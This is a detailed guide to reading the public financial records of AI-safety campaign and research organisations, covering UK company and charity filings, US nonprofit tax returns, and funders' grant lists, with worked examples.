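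When the notes give deferred income separately, the reader can add its increase to the increase in reserves. Deferred income rose by £600,000 and reserves by £250,000, so the company took in about £850,000 more than it spent in 2025. The reader subtracts a promised grant included in debtors. If the company had counted a £300,000 pledge as income before the money came, its reserves would be £300,000 higher but its bank balance would be the same.

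### ControlAI's accounts

The method should apply directly to ControlAI, whose British company is the best-known example in this field. However, web searches for the registered name that ControlAI gives, Secure Future Research Ltd, do not lead to the company's record at Companies House. Its filing history, type of accounts, reserves, staff numbers and year end have therefore not been established.

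The first details to check in the company's entry are its date of formation and any former names, because ControlAI was campaigning in 2023 and may have begun under another name or through another company. A company formed in 2023 would have had to file its first accounts by the end of September 2025 at the latest. If the company is younger than the campaign, its accounts leave out the campaign's early years. For each set of accounts, it is then useful to record the period covered, whether the company filed as a micro-entity or a small company, the reserves, the creditors and the average number of employees. Comparing the reserves at consecutive year ends gives the surplus or deficit for the period between them.

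Money that ControlAI moves between countries would be hard to see even then. The German lobby register records a 2025 gift from the British company to the American entity in Washington. In the British company's accounts, the gift is part of the year's spending and lowers the reserves, but filleted accounts may not show it in any other way. The employee count would cover only the British company's own staff, not the American entity's. Unless the company has chosen to publish its profit and loss account, its filings will not show whether outside estimates of ControlAI's budget are right, though they could rule out an estimate that is too low to pay for the staff.

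### Why the register of controllers does not name donors

Each company's entry has a page headed "Persons with significant control". It lists people with power over the company's decisions, though readers sometimes mistake it for a list of backers. A person belongs on the list if they hold more than 25 per cent of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of the directors, or otherwise have significant influence or control.

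A typical entry identifies who controls a company and has no field for gifts, grants or loans. Companies House's *AI TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, the record of a company unconnected with any campaign, lists one person, with their correspondence address, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence and nature of control, in this case at least 75 per cent of the voting rights. The company had earlier filed a statement that it had no registrable person, which it later withdrew.

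A company limited by guarantee has no shares, so the test for people with significant control depends mostly on votes. If three members have one vote each, each has a third of the votes and all three are listed. With four members, each has exactly 25 per cent, but the threshold is more than 25 per cent, so the company may correctly report that nobody qualifies. It is therefore normal for a campaign group to list nobody. A founder who gave no money may be listed, while a donor who provides nine-tenths of the budget but is not a member normally will not be.

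A funder would appear on the list if it had formal control, such as the right to appoint most of the board. If a funder is not listed, it is less likely to have that kind of control, provided the company has filed correctly. The list does not record the influence a funder has when the campaign would close without its next grant.

### A charity in the same field

Charities publish more about their finances. Safe AI London Ltd, which operates as the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), is both a company and a registered charity. The Charity Commission's entry, *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*, lists five trustees, including Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI. LISA's charitable objects are to advance education in AI safety, through research and contributions to public debate, and to protect the public by contributing to the safe development, governance and regulation of AI. It also lists providing buildings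 and facilities among its activities. LISA is closer to a research centre than to a protest group, so it is a useful comparison with ControlAI for disclosure, but not for size or tactics.

The Charity Commission's register entry for a charity shows its income and spending under financial history, and has a section for accounts and annual returns. A charity cannot use micro-entity accounts. Its accounts must include a statement of the year's income and spending by type, and they separate money that donors gave for a particular purpose from money that the trustees can use freely. Readers therefore don't have to infer income and spending from changes in reserves. If a charity's reserves rise by £250,000, its accounts also show whether it raised £1 million or £3 million.

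An organisation's charity disclosures start only when it registers as a charity. Safe AI London was incorporated as a company on 19 June 2023 and took its present name that October, but it did not register as a charity until 14 January 2025. For the nearly 19 months before that, a reader has to rely on the company register and ordinary small-company filings.

Even in full charity accounts, trustees do not have to name every donor. The accounts often name foundations, because a charity that holds money for a restricted purpose has to describe the fund, and the description commonly includes the funder. But a wealthy individual's unrestricted gift can be included in the total for donations without being identified, and gifts from trustees and people connected to them may appear only as a combined sum. Safe AI London's accounts could therefore show its exact income even if its traceable share,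 the part that public records link to a named original donor, were well below 100 per cent.

### The plan to make small companies file more

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 would close part of the gap by requiring small companies and micro-entities to file profit and loss accounts at Companies House. As of November 2026, the requirement is not in force and has no start date.

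In June 2025 the government announced that the change would take effect in April 2027, according to *Companies House accounts reforms*, a chronology by the accountants' body ACCA. After objections to making small companies' figures public, ministers paused the change to consult. On 9 June 2026 Companies House announced a compromise for April 2028. Small companies would file the profit and loss account but could opt out of publishing it, and only Companies House, law enforcement and HMRC would see the figures of companies that opted out. The same plan would have ended abridged accounts.

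In October 2026 the government paused the profit and loss requirement again. WiredGov's *Companies House update to accounts filing from April 2028*, a repost of the official announcement, says that companies may keep filing abridged and filleted accounts after 1 April 2028. From that date, companies will still have to file by software, and directors who claim exemption from audit will still have to make a fuller statement. ICAEW's *Small company filing options* and *The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act* predate the pause and describe the June plan, so someone who relies on either would expect new filings in 2028 that are no longer due.

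The case for the change was mainly about fraud. A company that exists only on paper can file a plausible balance sheet more easily than plausible figures for a year's trading. The government argued in June that fuller accounts would help tackle economic crime, give businesses reliable information and bring Britain into line with other countries. These reasons have little to do with campaign groups, which would have come under the rule simply because of their legal form.

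Investors objected on commercial grounds. In City AM's *Relief for startups as government U-turns on onerous Companies House rules* (July 2025), Chris Smith of the venture firm Playfair argued that a large customer could see that it supplied 60 per cent of a small firm's revenue and demand a discount, while competitors could use weak results to disparage the firm. Seb Wallace of Triple Point Ventures predicted that some founders would stop incorporating in Britain, but gave no figures. Both men invest in the kind of company they were defending. A campaign group has no customers to demand discounts, but a grantmaker that knew it supplied 60 per cent of a group's income could press it harder, although large grantmakers usually ask applicants for their full accounts anyway. Opponents would gain more, since they could see when a campaign was running out of money.

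The objection that prevailed in October concerned cost and duplication. Companies already send accounts to HMRC, and ministers want to explore a single filing under the slogan "tell Government once". HM Treasury's *Government slashes red tape and tariffs to give businesses breathing space* puts the savings from simpler company reporting at up to £290 million a year, but that figure covers the wider programme, not just this requirement. Duplication is a reason to collect the data once, but not by itself a reason to keep them from the public, since the government could build a single filing that published a few totals.

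Other changes may further reduce what companies put on the public record. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Firms freed from ‘pen-pushing paperwork’ and costly red tape* (September 2026) sets out plans to abolish directors' reports and exempt more companies from audit. Few small campaign companies publish a directors' report now, so little would be lost. A wider audit exemption would matter more for the few large groups that still need an audit.

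If the profit and loss requirement returned in its original form, readers would no longer have to infer a company's income from its reserves. The invented company would have to show whether it had raised £1 million or £3 million. The June version would have let companies opt out of publishing, so a campaign could still have kept its income private.

Neither version would identify the donors. The standard profit and loss account for a micro-entity has a few lines, including turnover, other income, staff costs and "other charges". A single £1 million grant from a foundation would produce the same total as 20,000 gifts of £50. "Other charges" could include an advertising campaign, a consultant's fee and a gift to an affiliate in Washington.

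## Reading American nonprofit tax returns

American campaign groups have to publish their income and spending, which small British companies can leave out, on Form 990. The IRS has its own search for these returns, the news organisation ProPublica runs a free database of them, and several commercial directories rearrange the same data. The directories save time but contain mistakes. For instance, GrantExec's *Redwood Research Group Inc* describes Redwood, a research nonprofit in California, as a private foundation, although Redwood files the return of an ordinary charity.

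According to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, a nonprofit with less than $200,000 of revenue and less than $500,000 of assets can file a shorter form, the 990-EZ. One with less than $50,000 of revenue only has to send an electronic postcard, which contains no accounts. ProPublica leaves the postcards out of its database, so a group missing from it may be very small or may be a project inside a fiscal sponsor.

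### One return from top to bottom

The 2024 return of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying sister organisation of the Center for AI Safety, illustrates most of what a reader needs to know about these filings. Siviq, a website that republishes electronically filed returns, reproduces it almost field by field. Each Form 990 also gives the previous year's totals.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
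| Contributions | $718,870 | $3,532,366 |
| Investment income | $0 | $44,787 |
| Total revenue | $718,870 | $3,577,153 |
| Total expenses | $139,139 | $2,394,762 |
| Surplus | $579,731 | $1,182,391 |
| Net assets at year end | $579,731 | $1,762,122 |

Almost all of the fund's revenue came from contributions, a line that combines gifts from foundations, companies and individuals. The balance sheet shows no unpaid pledges at the end of the year, so promises of future money did not inflate the total. Revenue rose fivefold and expenses seventeenfold, but the fund was formed in 2023 and hired its executive director that September, so its 2023 figures cover a few months of activity and are a poor base for a growth rate.

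The expenses section has columns for programmes, management and fundraising. The fund put 95 per cent of its spending under programmes, though each filer decides how to divide shared costs. The rows, which list types of expense, are more informative. The fund spent $570,202 on four employees, less than a quarter of the total, and nearly three quarters on fees to outsiders: $501,237 for lobbyists, $476,914 for lawyers, $15,222 for accountants and $765,098 for "other" services. Estimating its spending from headcount, as one has to do with many British companies, would have given a correct minimum but missed most of the money.

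The return does not show who received those fees. Filers must name their five highest-paid contractors that received more than $100,000. The Action Fund reported none above that level, which, if correct, means that at least 18 firms or people shared about $1.76 million. Filers are also supposed to itemise "other" fees in Schedule O, the form's space for notes, when they exceed a tenth of expenses. The fund's "other" fees were almost a third of its expenses, but the notes in Siviq's copy cover only governance, so a donor would have to ask the fund what the $765,098 paid for.

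"Net assets" is the American term for reserves. The fund's $1.76 million in net assets would have covered almost nine months of spending at the 2024 rate, and no donor had restricted its use.

The pay section lists directors, officers and the best-paid staff. Varun Krovi, the executive director, received $293,975 including benefits, and Nathan Calvin, the senior policy counsel, received $132,280. Dan Hendrycks, the president, worked five hours a week without pay. Siviq puts the fund's top salary in the 95th percentile for similar nonprofits, which it selects by size, tax status and field. That comparison does not account for what policy lawyers and lobbyists earn elsewhere.

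This return has no Schedule C, the schedule for lobbying and political activity. Charities that lobby must file one, but a 501(c)(4) has to do so only if it takes part in election campaigns or collects certain membership dues, and the Action Fund reported doing neither. Its lobbying appears only as the $501,237 in fees to outside lobbyists, which is an undercount because it leaves out the time the fund's own staff spent on lawmakers. In the same year, the fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, which the governor vetoed.

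Because the law limits lobbying by charities, they disclose more about it than 501(c)(4)s, which can lobby freely. The IRS's *Schedule C (Form 990)* (2024) has a separate part for charities that have made the 501(h) election, which Holly Elmore planned for PauseAI US. In that part, charities report what they spent on lobbying lawmakers and on appeals to the public, and compare it with their legal limits.

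Two answers in the Action Fund's return are hard to reconcile. The fund reported having no related organisation, which in tax law usually means one under common control. It also reported that its finances were included in consolidated audited accounts, which normally combine organisations under common control. If the fund had treated the Center for AI Safety as related, it would have had to name the charity in Schedule R and report what the charity paid Hendrycks. The two answers may rest on different tests of control, but reporting no related organisation does not prove that the sister bodies are financially separate.

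The auditors' expense total is $98,798 higher than the one on Form 990 because it includes donated services and the free use of premises, which the form leaves out of revenue and expenses. Donated advertising or legal work can therefore make a campaign larger than its return shows.

PauseAI US is a much smaller example. For 2024, Lucido Data, a directory of nonprofit pay, lists revenue of $288,000, expenses of $249,000, five unpaid officers and no paid executives. Those figures would leave out any grants made to the group's leaders personally.

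### Why the donors' names are missing

Schedule B lists large donors, generally those who gave $5,000 or more. Many publicly supported charities can use a higher threshold of 2 per cent of total contributions, which is $200,000 for a charity that raises $10 million. In the electronic copy of the Action Fund's return, every donor field, including the amount, reads "RESTRICTED". The copy has only one set of donor fields, but the IRS may have left a single placeholder, so this doesn't show that the fund had only one large donor.

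Federal law allows charities and 501(c)(4)s to remove donors' names and addresses from the public copies of their tax returns. They generally cannot remove the amounts, unless an amount would identify the donor. A reader who asks a group for its public inspection copy might therefore learn, for example, that one unnamed person gave $2 million of a total of $3.5 million. Private foundations cannot remove donors' names.

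Charities still have to give their major donors' names to the IRS. Under a 2020 Treasury rule, 501(c)(4)s report only the amounts, but they must keep the names in case the IRS asks for them during an examination. The Treasury first made this change in 2018 without public consultation. Montana and New Jersey sued, and a federal court threw out that version in 2019.

In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court voted six to three to limit states' power to demand donors' names. It struck down California's requirement that charities raising money there give the state an unredacted Schedule B. The Court held that such a demand must be narrowly tailored to an important public interest, and California had collected lists from tens of thousands of charities but rarely used them to begin investigations. The ruling did not stop the IRS from collecting charities' donor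 lists or change the disclosure rules for election spending.

The case for donor privacy is that disclosure may harm donors. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court protected the membership lists of a civil-rights organisation whose members had faced violence and lost jobs. Governments have also failed to keep donor lists secret. California accidentally published nearly 2,000 confidential Schedule Bs on its website, and the IRS once released the donor list of the National Organization for Marriage, which opposed same-sex marriage. In the AI field, an engineer who gives to a campaign for strict limits on her employer's products has reason to want anonymity.

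Those who favour disclosure argue that lawmakers and voters can't judge a campaign properly without knowing who pays for it. A company could fund a group that presents itself as a citizens' movement, and foreign donors, whom the law bars from funding American elections, could pass money through a 501(c)(4). Justice Sotomayor, dissenting in *Bonta*, objected that the majority had protected every donor without asking which of them faced reprisals. The essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, compares AI safety, which has no equivalent rule, with drug research, where institutions require disclosure when a company funds the body that evaluates its products.

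The case for donor privacy is strongest for individuals of modest means and weakest for foundations that already publish many of their grants. A much higher reporting threshold would keep most of those individuals anonymous while revealing where most of the money comes from. Current federal law gives a $5 million donor to a 501(c)(4) the same privacy as a $5,000 donor.

### Looking for the donor in the giver's return

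When a nonprofit withholds donors' names from the public copy of Schedule B, a reader can often find them through the donors' own returns, because donors that are themselves nonprofits must report the grants they make. Private foundations list each grant's recipient, purpose and amount on Form 990-PF, with grants paid during the year separated from those approved for later payment. Other nonprofits use Schedule I of Form 990, which names American organisations that received more than $5,000.

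Cause IQ, a directory built from tax returns, lists a $5,160,000 grant from the Good Ventures Foundation to the Center for AI Safety. That is equal to 77 per cent of the center's 2022 revenue of $6,660,060, but the two figures may come from different years, because the directory records when it found the grant and not when the foundation paid it.

Grantable's *Pauseai Us* lists only one grant to PauseAI US, $100,000 in 2024 from Manifold for Charity, the legal name of Manifund. That is about 35 per cent of the group's revenue for the year, but Manifund was its fiscal sponsor and passes on other people's money, so the share traceable to the original donors may be lower. The grant's stated purpose is "PauseAI US 2025 through Q2". If PauseAI US counted it as 2024 income, its surplus of about $39,000 that year would have been a deficit of about $61,000 without this money meant for 2025.

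Readers cannot use tax returns to trace a grant from a donor-advised fund to the original donor, because the returns name the fund's sponsor but not the account holders. Part I of the IRS's *Supplemental Financial Statements* (2024), better known as Schedule D, requires only the number of accounts and totals such as the value of contributions to them. A large sponsor may make many thousands of grants a year on behalf of donors with opposing politics, so a grant to a campaign does not necessarily mean that the sponsor supports it.

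A public charity or 501(c)(4) reports foreign grants in Schedule F, which requires the region, purpose and amount but not the names of foreign organisations. Britain falls within "Europe", so an American grant to a London campaign may appear as a sum sent to Europe for "AI policy". Funders sometimes describe the purpose specifically enough to identify the recipient, but they don't have to. Private foundations do have to name foreign recipients.

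| Giver | Where it reports grants | American recipient | British recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Form 990-PF | Named | Named |
| Public charity or 501(c)(4) | Schedules I and F | Named if it received over $5,000 | Region, purpose and amount only |
| Sponsor of a donor-advised fund | Schedules I and F | Named, but the original donor is not | Region, purpose and amount only; the original donor is not named |
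| Individual or private company | No public return | Not shown | Not shown |

Whether an outsider can see an American grant to a British campaign therefore depends on which legal entity pays it. If the Good Ventures Foundation gave money to ControlAI's British company, its return would list the recipient by name, probably as Secure Future Research Ltd. If the Coefficient Giving Action Fund made the same grant, its return would show it as one sum among others sent to Europe, without the recipient's name. Failing to find a grant in these returns is weak evidence that none was made, unless all the likely donors are private foundations.

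Some organisations, such as the Future of Life Institute, both campaign and make grants. Subtracting the grants in Schedules I and F from total expenses gives a rough figure for what such an organisation spent on its own work.

### How old the newest return is

A nonprofit whose financial year ends in December has to file by 15 May, but it can get an automatic six-month extension. The extended deadline for 2025 returns was Monday 16 November 2026, because the 15th fell on a Sunday. Many groups use the full extension. Krovi signed the Action Fund's 2024 return on 17 November 2025, the last permitted day.

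Publication adds a further delay. According to Cause IQ, the IRS received the Action Fund's 2023 return on 15 November 2024. The directory posted the figures eight weeks later, on 9 January 2025. A reader who looks up such a group in December 2026 will therefore probably find nothing newer than the 2024 return, which covers spending from nearly two to nearly three years earlier.

Some returns appear sooner because the organisations file before the extended deadline. ProPublica's page on the California Merchants Safety Association, a trade group unconnected with AI, already includes the year to December 2025. Groups whose financial years end in June or September have different filing deadlines.

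Readers can get a nonprofit's return before it appears in the databases. Once a nonprofit has filed, it must show its return to anyone who asks in person and answer a written request within 30 days, unless it has already put the return online. A reader who emails in December 2026 can therefore get the 2025 return, which is a year newer than the one in the databases. ControlAI's American entity is worth asking, since 2025 was probably its first year. The return should give its income and spending, though the public copy can leave out the British company's name as a donor.

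### Redwood Research's missing revenue

Redwood Research tests methods for keeping AI systems under control and does not campaign, but its tax returns show how a reader can misjudge any group that depends on a few large grants. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026) opened with the fall in Redwood's revenue from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, and commented: "The work continued. The contributions didn't." The essay acknowledged that a grant cycle might have ended, but presented the fall as a sign that the field's funding is fragile.

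ProPublica has Redwood's returns from its first year onwards.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13,904,248 | $2,341,569 | $11,562,679 |
| 2022 | $12,049,894 | $12,759,191 | $10,853,382 |
| 2023 | $10,036,347 | $12,590,834 | $8,298,895 |
| 2024 | $22,060 | $2,922,498 | $6,497,522 |

In 2021 Redwood raised nearly six times what it spent, but in each of the next three years it spent more than it raised. Over the four years, revenue came to $36.0 million and expenses to $30.6 million. Donors probably made multi-year gifts, which Redwood counted as income at the start and spent over the following years.

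The returns support only part of this. Large sums that funders had promised but not yet paid would appear on the balance sheet as grants receivable. Siviq lists $75,586 in grants receivable for Redwood at the end of 2023 and none a year later. Money that donors had set aside for later years would usually appear as restricted, and Redwood reported no restricted net assets at either date. It held $8.3 million in unrestricted net assets at the start of 2024, enough for nearly three years at that year's rate of spending, so it had raised money ahead of need. The returns do not give the terms of the grants, so it is only an inference that donors intended the money to last for several years.

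The second cause of the fall was that Constellation, a shared office Redwood ran in Berkeley where other AI-safety groups also worked, became a separate nonprofit in 2023. Cause IQ's *Program areas at Redwood Research Group* lists Constellation among Redwood's earlier programmes. Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center* records that Redwood gave the new nonprofit a $4,341,360 grant that a donor had restricted to Constellation's use, along with other assets.

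Redwood's 2023 return lists two grants to other organisations totalling $5,095,655, according to GrantExec. If the smaller grant was exactly $200,000, the larger was $4,895,655, the same amount that Constellation reported receiving in contributions that year. All of Constellation's 2023 contributions therefore seem to have come from Redwood. Adding the two organisations' 2023 revenue would give about $16 million and count $4.9 million of it twice.

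The transfer also explains much of the fall in expenses, but Redwood did become much smaller. Excluding grants to others, it spent about $7.5 million in 2023. In 2024 it spent about $2.2 million, excluding another $679,955 that went to Constellation as a $250,000 grant and improvements to the office. Salaries fell from $3.3 million to about $740,000, partly because some staff went with the office. The 2023 return also lists four researchers who left during that year, when revenue was still $10 million, so the missing revenue of 2024 cannot have caused them to leave.

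Readers can also mistake a fall in total assets for spending. The essay describes Redwood as "burning through assets" that fell from $12 million to $6.5 million, but $3.6 million of that fall matched a drop in what Redwood owed. Net assets fell by only $1.8 million, and cash and savings rose from $5.6 million to $6.1 million. The year's deficit was $2.9 million, but a $1.1 million accounting adjustment made the fall in net assets smaller. Form 990 includes a reconciliation that shows such adjustments. A small British company's balance sheet does not, so an estimate of its surplus from the change in reserves may miss them.

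In November 2025 Coefficient Giving awarded Redwood a grant of $36,566,000, according to TNW, slightly more than the combined revenue on Redwood's first four returns. The essay, published after the award, does not mention it. If the grant was unconditional, all of it would normally count as income for 2025, and Redwood's revenue would appear to be more than 1,600 times the previous year's. A reader would need the funder's own records to spread the grant over the years it covers.

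## Reading the grant lists that donors publish

Tax returns appear late and can omit both the original donor and the name of a foreign recipient. Many large funders supply some of the missing information by publishing lists of the grants they have made or recommended. These lists can name a recipient within weeks of the decision and often give the purpose of the grant. No law requires funders to publish them, and each funder decides which grants to include, when to add them and how to categorise them. It can also change or delete entries without notice. An entry is therefore good evidence that the funder chose to support a group, but a missing entry is only weak evidence that it did not.

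### Coefficient Giving's list and its conflicting totals

Coefficient Giving publishes the largest list in the field. Each entry gives the grant's title, recipient, fund or focus area, amount and award date, and usually links to a short page on the grant's purpose. The list is best read as a record of commitments, so its total for a year can differ widely from what Coefficient paid out that year. The three-year grant to FAR.AI, for example, has a single entry dated September 2025, so it should not appear when a reader filters the list for 2026, even though FAR.AI will still be receiving the money.

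The total for AI also depends on which headings a reader adds up, so at least three figures for 2025 are in use. Most of the AI grants are in the Navigating Transformative AI Fund, for which Manifund counted 189 grants in 2025 and 75 in 2026, up to mid-October. The Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund lists another 43 grants for 2025, but that fund covers more than AI.

| Figure for 2025 | What it counts |
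|---|---|
| $324.3 million | Listed grants of the Navigating Transformative AI Fund |
| $351 million | What Coefficient says it committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| $409.3 million | Listed grants of both funds |

Commentators also cite a figure of $336 million for all of Coefficient's AI-safety grants since 2017. It cannot be a current total, because the Navigating Transformative AI Fund alone lists $564.9 million for 2025 and part of 2026. Most likely, someone added up the list before it included the large grants of 2025, and others repeated the sum without its date. The figure may also be low because it is based on a narrow definition of AI safety. That the figure is out of date is an inference from the arithmetic, but Coefficient's own statements support it. They put its commitments for 2024 and 2025 at $519 million.

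Even a careful sum from the list will be too low, because some very large grants are missing. Manifund found no entry for three of them: $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, which Coefficient announced in July 2026; more than $70 million to Redwood Research over two years; and $10 million towards an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Together they come to at least $240 million, about as much as the 75 grants listed for 2026. Coefficient had named all three in public, so it was not trying to hide them. Some political grants may be missing for other reasons, and outsiders have no way to count those.

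The figures also change after the year has ended. In the second half of September 2026, the 2025 total for the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, which suggests Coefficient moved grants to another year or heading. In the next two weeks, it added a grant to the fund's 2026 list. Anyone who quotes a total from the list should give the date they accessed it and save a copy.

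Support for companies is even harder to find. Coefficient said in October 2026 that when it and Good Ventures invest in for-profit AI or biosecurity companies, they will by default give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, to avoid a financial interest in firms that AI policy would affect. It expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. An investment in an AI-security company could therefore appear in public records as a gift to a malaria charity.

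### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund arrives at a figure

The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls itself a "virtual fund" because it organises applications and evaluations for donors instead of holding most of the money itself. In its evaluation method, the S-Process, each recommender estimates how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant organisation (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). For example, a recommender with $200,000 to allocate might value the first $100,000 for group A at 10 points per dollar, further money for A at 4, and money for group B at 6. The software would then give A the first $100,000 and B the rest.

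Tallinn makes similar estimates about the recommenders, which determine how much of his money he allocates by each one's judgement. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their numbers, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts. The system favours a project that one recommender strongly wants over one that all of them mildly like. A grant therefore does not show that the whole panel, or Tallinn, agrees with a campaign's demands.

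In 2025 twelve recommenders were divided into three tracks, and the announcement shows how much each track contributed to a recommendation. The recommended grant for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, was $1,607,000. The six Main Track recommenders accounted for $46,000 of this and the three Freedom Track recommenders for $1,561,000. Two of the Main Track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI, so the breakdown helps readers check for conflicts of interest, although it does not show what each person recommended.

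A round takes months, so the fund also makes "speculation grants" in advance. Around 40 people can approve them, each from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000, and Manifund reports that more than 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. The advance counts towards the final recommendation, so the organisation is due the larger of the two sums in total, and it keeps the whole advance even if the round recommends less. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had an advance of $285,000 and a recommendation of $772,000, so it was due $772,000 in total. Adding the two figures would overstate the grant by $285,000.

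The fund's home page lists its recommendations since 2019 in a single table, which is the easiest place to search. The table shows the recommended amount even when the group had already been awarded a larger advance. The 2025 entry for the Secure AI Project is $383,000, but its advance was $520,000. The entry for the Center for AI Safety is $289,000, but its advance was $433,911. Excess advances totalled $0.59 million across the round, so the fund reported that it had recommended $34.33 million but expected to distribute $34.92 million.

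The gap was much wider in the second half of 2023, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) published three totals for one round. The S-Process recommendations came to $9.16 million. Adding $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme whose largest funder was Tallinn, brought the total to $18.78 million. Adding advances and a direct gift from Tallinn that exceeded the recommendations brought it to $21.29 million. All three figures are correct, and a writer could accurately cite any of them by stating what it includes.

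The table on the home page leaves out much of the Lightspeed money. It lists $370,000 for that round to Palisade Research, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour and presents the results to policymakers and the public. The 2023 announcement lists $565,627, with $164,000 from the S-Process and $401,627 from Lightspeed. The difference of about $195,500 matches the first instalment of the Lightspeed grant. The announcement also lists $20,000 for PauseAI and $88,900 for an "Elmore AI Moratorium Movement", presumably the work of Holly Elmore before PauseAI US had its exemption. Neither grant is in the main table, so someone who searched only that table would conclude that this network first supported PauseAI in 2026.

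Some recommendations never reach a public list. Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the process, acknowledged that in 2026 it did not pass on some grants that evaluators recommended. It also says it does not want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. That policy could affect protest groups more than laboratories, although PauseAI Global received one of the round's larger recommendations.

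### The donor and the payee in each row

On the home page, the 2026 row for PauseAI Global lists $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz. The receiving charity is Stichting PauseAI, the movement's Dutch foundation, which is also the receiving charity for a separate $38,000 recommendation to PauseAI Deutschland. A search by organisation therefore gives $1,497,000 for PauseAI Global, while a search by receiving charity gives $1,535,000 for the foundation. The larger figure is the one to look for in the Dutch accounts, and the smaller one is the better measure of support for the international group.

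The listed source may also not be the original donor. Many rows from 2019 and 2020 give the source as "SFF DAF", a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports research, and that money came from Tallinn's donations. A reader would find the account in the row and the community foundation in the tax return, but could trace the money to Tallinn only through the fund's own history.

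Other rows contain money that did not come from Tallinn. In the second half of 2023, for example, the Future of Life Institute provided $769,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Attributing every recommendation to Tallinn would overstate his giving, and adding the institute's own grants to the table's total could count that $769,000 twice.

### Matching pledges and Palisade's 2025 grant

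In 2025 the fund began offering matching pledges from Tallinn, with applicants choosing the matching rate and deadline. Asking for part of the money as a pledge improved an applicant's evaluation, because the software took into account the outside money they would have to raise. The fund hoped the pledges would bring in new donors and make organisations less dependent on the fund. Four of the 29 pledges show how much the terms vary.

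| Recipient | Maximum pledge | Paid per outside dollar | Outside money needed for the full pledge | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | $696,000 | $0.25 | $2,784,000 | 30 September 2026 |
| MIRI | $1,392,000 | $1 | $1,392,000 | 31 December 2025 |
| Palisade Research | $928,000 | $1 | $928,000 | 31 March 2026 |
| Flourishing Future Foundation | $270,000 | $3 | $90,000 | 30 June 2026 |

The Flourishing Future Foundation could claim its whole pledge with a modest fundraising drive, while GovAI needed to raise almost $2.8 million. Recipients apply for the matching money after the end of each quarter. They can also exclude named donors from the match, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*. An organisation with one big backer might exclude that backer to push itself to find others, and the backer's gifts would then release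 no matching money.

The fund's home page lists Palisade's 2025 grant as "$10,000 +$1,123,000‡", from Tallinn to Palisade itself for general support. According to a note under the table, ‡ marks money that depends on the organisation raising outside funds. The total is $1,133,000, of which only $10,000 had no matching condition.

The 2025 announcement gives the same total but splits it differently, into a speculation grant of $205,000 and a matching pledge of $928,000. A reader of only the announcement would probably assume that Palisade already had $205,000. The two versions differ by $195,000, probably because the fund had made most of the advance on matching terms. The announcement reports $0.88 million of such conditional advances across the round. The rows for MIRI and for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, differ between the two pages in the same way,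 by exactly the size of their advances.

Neither page shows whether Palisade raised the outside money. Its receipts from the 2025 round could have been between $10,000 and $1,133,000, and narrowing that range would require Palisade's own accounts or a statement from the group. In 2026 the fund recommended another $482,000 from Tallinn and $1,360,000 from Moskovitz, with no matching condition. If the donors complete the 2026 grants, the two rounds together are worth between $1.85 million and $2.98 million to Palisade. Reporting the total as "nearly $3 million" would assume that Palisade received the maximum amount in 2025.

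People who copy lists often drop the symbol. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Flourishing Future Foundation (FFF)* lists the grant as $300K, although its notes keep the original "$30,000 +$270,000‡". A spreadsheet built from the headline figures would omit the condition. Similarly, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* describes the round as money the fund "allocated", which is reasonable for studying the recommenders' priorities but doesn't measure what recipients received.

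### Recommended, committed, paid and spent

A grant goes through up to four stages, and different lists record different ones.

| Stage | What has happened | Where a reader can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | An adviser or panel has proposed a sum | Survival and Flourishing Fund's table |
| Committed | The funder has promised the money, perhaps over several years or on conditions | Coefficient Giving's list; most press releases |
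| Paid | The money has left the funder | Private foundations' tax returns; BlueDot's running totals; completed donations on Manifund |
| Spent | The recipient has used the money | The recipient's accounts, but rarely grant by grant |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in its 2025 round. When it published the results, it had already distributed $6.15 million of this through speculation grants. Another $18.47 million was awaiting distribution, and the remaining $9.71 million, 28 per cent of the total, depended on matching. The announcement gives these figures only for the round as a whole, so it doesn't show whether a particular group had been paid.

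Some money never gets past the first or second stage. Manifund notes that the Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. The plan seems not to have gone ahead, and it is no longer on the foundation's website. Someone who recorded the announcement as a grant would have no later notice to remove it.

The opposite error is also possible, because a group may spend money before it receives the grant. A group that expects a payment in January can hire in November and cover the salaries from its reserves. Its spending then rises in a year when the funder's records show no payment.

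### Lists of small donors, and funders without a list

Manifund's public project pages list individual contributions from small donors as well as foundations, often with the donors' comments. Readers can trace a campaign's early support down to gifts far below $5,000, the level at which tax returns begin to list donors. However, a profile name may not identify a person, and some accounts belong to professional funds or to regrantors, who give away other people's money. Counting the names on a page would overestimate the number of independent donors.

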